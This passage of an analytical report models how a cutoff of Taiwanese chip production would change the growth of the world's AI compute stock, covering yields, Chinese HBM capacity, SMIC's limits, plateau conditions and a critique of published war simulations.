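After two years, the surviving share matters most and the growth rate, g, hardly matters. The two matter about equally after five years, and after ten years the growth rate changes the answer 26-fold. The retirement rate never changes the answer by more than a factor of 1.4, so most of the uncertainty about chip lifetimes has little effect. A small error in g, however, becomes a very large error in the 2036 stock.

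The surviving share, f, and the growth rate are probably linked. A producer that starts with poor yields and weak designs has a lower f but more easy improvements ahead than one that starts with TSMC's yields and Nvidia's designs. The extreme combinations in the ranges above are therefore less likely than the middle ones.

The date of the cutoff also matters, although it is not in the formula. If Taiwan stopped production at the end of 2027 instead, the starting stock on the trend would be 130 million H100e. If the surviving factories then made 12 million H100e in 2028, the same number as in the table, the stock at the end of that year would still be about 130 million, twice the figure for the earlier cutoff. The surviving share would be lower, at 15%, but only because world production had grown in the meantime.

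### Which sources of growth run out?

Some ways of making more compute at a fixed node have limits, which are fairly easy to estimate for a producer in SMIC's position.

| Source of growth | Largest further gain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer defects | 2.2 times | Yield cannot pass 100% |
| Better chip design and higher clock speed | up to 2.6 times | Good ideas for a fixed number of transistors |
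| Denser process without EUV | 1.2 times | More printing passes, higher cost |
| Better software | 1.3 times, if already tuned | Utilisation cannot pass 100% |
| More dies per package, stacked logic | little per wafer | Each chip uses more wafers |
| Taking wafers from other products | about 3 times for Chinese memory | The other products run out |
| New logic, memory and packaging lines | no fixed limit | Money, equipment and trained staff |
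| New power plants and data centres | no fixed limit | Money, and about two years for a large site |

The first figure assumes that SMIC reaches TSMC's defect density, which would raise the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 79%. The second is the part of Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 that die area and transistor density don't explain. Some of it comes from faster transistors, so a producer stuck at 7 nm could not recover all of it.

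Together, the first three gains would raise output by a factor of about 7, equal to only two years of growth at the current rate. Spread over five years, they would add 47% a year. After that, output would be higher than without them but would grow no faster.

Unlike the other three, better software does not change H100e, which measures peak speed, but it raises useful compute on every chip already installed. After a cutoff, this would be one of the quickest gains because it needs no factory.

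Huawei plans a fourfold gain per chip by 2028, mostly by using more silicon in each chip. Putting more dies in a package helps when the number of packages or network links is the limit, but a wafer yields little more compute than before, so the gain per chip can overstate growth in total compute.

Lasting growth would come mainly from new factories, and logic and memory factories are added slowly. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by a third a year from 2025 to 2027. Varadarajan and colleagues projected that American capacity would a little more than triple in ten years, or grow about 12% a year. Packaging capacity can grow much faster, and TSMC's increased ninefold in three years. Over a long period, logic and memory capacity would therefore limit growth in AI compute to perhaps 10% to 30% a year.

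Combining 1.3 with the 47% annual gain from better yields, design and density gives growth of about 1.9 times a year for five years, then 1.3 times a year after that. Someone looking only at the first five years would conclude that growth had nearly returned to normal.

Higher spending can speed up construction, but only after a delay. Before new lines open, extra money mostly raises the price of chips from existing lines.

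### Do the Chinese estimates show a plateau?

Huawei's expected output looks nearly flat from 2026 to 2028, going from 0.88 million to about 1 million H100e, and then rises 12- to 18-fold by 2030. It looks flat largely because the 2026 figure includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory and chips without HBM, while the 2028 figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM.

| Huawei's output, million H100e | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
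|---|---|---|---|
| All sources of memory | 0.88 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Chinese HBM only | 0.12 | about 1 | 12–18 |
| Chinese HBM only, without the expected gain in compute per gigabyte after 2028 | 0.12 | about 1 | 4–6 |

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output grows about eightfold in two years, or by a factor of 2.9 a year. Nvidia's output grows from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period, or by a factor of 2.1 a year. Huawei's share therefore doubles from about 0.5% to 1%. The apparent plateau comes from the end of imported memory, which hides growth in domestic supply.

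The growth in compute up to 2028 comes from more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not better chips. Under Epoch AI's inputs, Huawei's usable HBM rises about twelvefold, but compute per gigabyte falls by a third because the Ascend 960 has three times the memory of the 950DT and only twice the compute. Most of the increase in HBM comes from more memory wafers, and most of the rest from better yields.

Much of the later growth also comes from moving existing memory lines to HBM, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. Its total memory capacity would triple, and the share used for HBM would rise from 9% to more than 30%, so moving existing lines contributes slightly more than building new ones. Once HBM takes most of CXMT's wafers, further growth would have to come from new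 construction, which alone would increase capacity by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

These are forecasts, so they are more a check on the reasoning than evidence of what will happen. They suggest that a country starting from almost nothing can grow faster than the leader for several years, but that its growth would then slow towards the rate at which it can build factories. The fast growth might end early, because 12 to 18 million H100e would need more logic wafers than Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make in 2026.

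### The case for a drop followed by near-normal growth

People who expect growth to recover can point out that finer transistors contributed less to past growth than the pace of new Nvidia chips suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much compute per dollar as the H100 at the end of 2025, though both use 5 nm-class processes. Epoch AI also found that performance per dollar doubled when Blackwell chips became the majority of new spending, a gain that did not require a new node.

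Prices of newer wafers support the same conclusion. N3P fits about 1.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre as Blackwell's 5 nm-class process, but a 3 nm wafer costs between 1.2 and 1.6 times as much, so a buyer gets at most 36% more transistors per dollar. Spread over the two years between Blackwell and Rubin, that gain is under two fifths of the improvement in performance per dollar each year.

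Huawei's position relative to Nvidia is also consistent with a level effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, and TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. A constant lag would mean Huawei and Nvidia are improving at the same average rate.

The only published simulation of a Taiwan war's effect on compute assumes this without a supporting argument. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* follows two fictional companies, one American and one Chinese, from the 2025 forecast AI 2027. After an invasion, the American company's monthly additions of compute fall 12- to 18-fold, then grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, as before.

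At that rate, the American company would be adding as much compute as before within two and a half years. With g = 1.5, this would take six to seven years. The post's growth rate is the product of a 2.25-fold yearly rise in world compute production and a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the share used for AI. That share cannot exceed 100%, so part of the assumed growth would end even without a war.

The starting drop is probably too deep for case A. The post assumes that American and Chinese domestic chips together make up 10% or less of the former world market, and that American companies' share of that market would fall from over 90% to between 5% and 7.5%. It gives no source for these figures. The Arizona plant alone could supply much more than that. The post also says an invasion would force both countries to rely on their own chips, but its code cuts only the American company's supply, while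 the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

The simulation leaves out retirements, the two years needed to move designs, and any limit from memory or packaging. In it, the American company also gets 2.5 times more compute by taking over its rivals' chips, which doesn't add to the total supply.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* contains no simulation but calls for one, particularly one comparing how fast American and Chinese production would increase. It points out that well-known AI forecasts omit the possibility of war. Its most useful point is that if both sides destroyed each other's factories, the United States might keep an advantage because it already has more chips installed. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, about seven times as much as in China.

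### The case for a widening gap

The recovery argument is stronger if money, rather than wafers, limits production. A buyer limited by money can purchase more cheap 7 nm wafers in place of a few expensive 3 nm ones, but one limited by wafers loses the whole gain in density, which was 1.6 times between Blackwell and Rubin, or 26% a year. Wafers would be scarce after a cutoff, so a producer stuck at 7 nm would need 26% more of them each year to match that one source of its competitors' growth.

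Gains at the leading edge also compound. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of 1.6 nm-class logic, and Epoch AI estimates its density at over 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's chips of that year will have about 137 million. The gap in density per chip would grow from two times to nearly four, and larger packages would widen it further. But stacking two layers takes twice as many wafers, so output per wafer would still differ by only about two times.

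Design improvements may also come to depend on the node. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's work on the accelerator wall, described earlier, suggests that each new design gains less when transistor counts stop growing. The doubling from the H100 to Blackwell shows that one generation can improve a great deal without a finer process, but not that three or four generations in a row could.

If production at a fixed node grew 1.9 times a year for five years while the leading edge grew 2.5 times a year, the gap would widen by 31% a year and almost quadruple. If fixed-node growth then slowed to 1.3 times a year, the gap would nearly double every year. It would widen more slowly if leading-edge growth also slowed, which seems likely given its spending and power needs.

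This argument applies best to case B, where the leading edge keeps moving for everyone else, and to case C if the ban lasts. In case A, other companies could build leading-edge plants within three to five years, so a fixed node would mostly delay growth until those plants opened.

### When would compute stop growing?

If production stopped growing, the stock would settle where yearly production equals yearly retirements:

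final stock = yearly production / d

If production held at 20 million H100e a year and 10% of the stock were retired annually, the stock would eventually level off at 200 million, nearly four times the 2026 level. It would reach about 150 million after ten years, so it would keep growing throughout that decade even though production was flat. With 20% retirement, it would level off at 100 million.

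A deep cut followed by no growth would instead shrink the stock. If production stayed at 5% of its 2026 level, the stock would eventually settle at about 17 million, less than chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Production is unlikely to plateau in case A, because new factories would be very profitable at today's prices for compute, and companies would build them unless something stopped them.

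In case B, AI compute could plateau because of a lack of equipment. SMIC depends on immersion scanners that only foreign companies make, and without new ones it could expand 7 nm production only by moving machines from other products or using them more efficiently. Compute could also plateau in case C if a government ban limited older chips as well as leading-edge ones. Both plateaus would depend on governments continuing to enforce the limits, and the one in case B would also depend on China failing to make its own immersion scanners.
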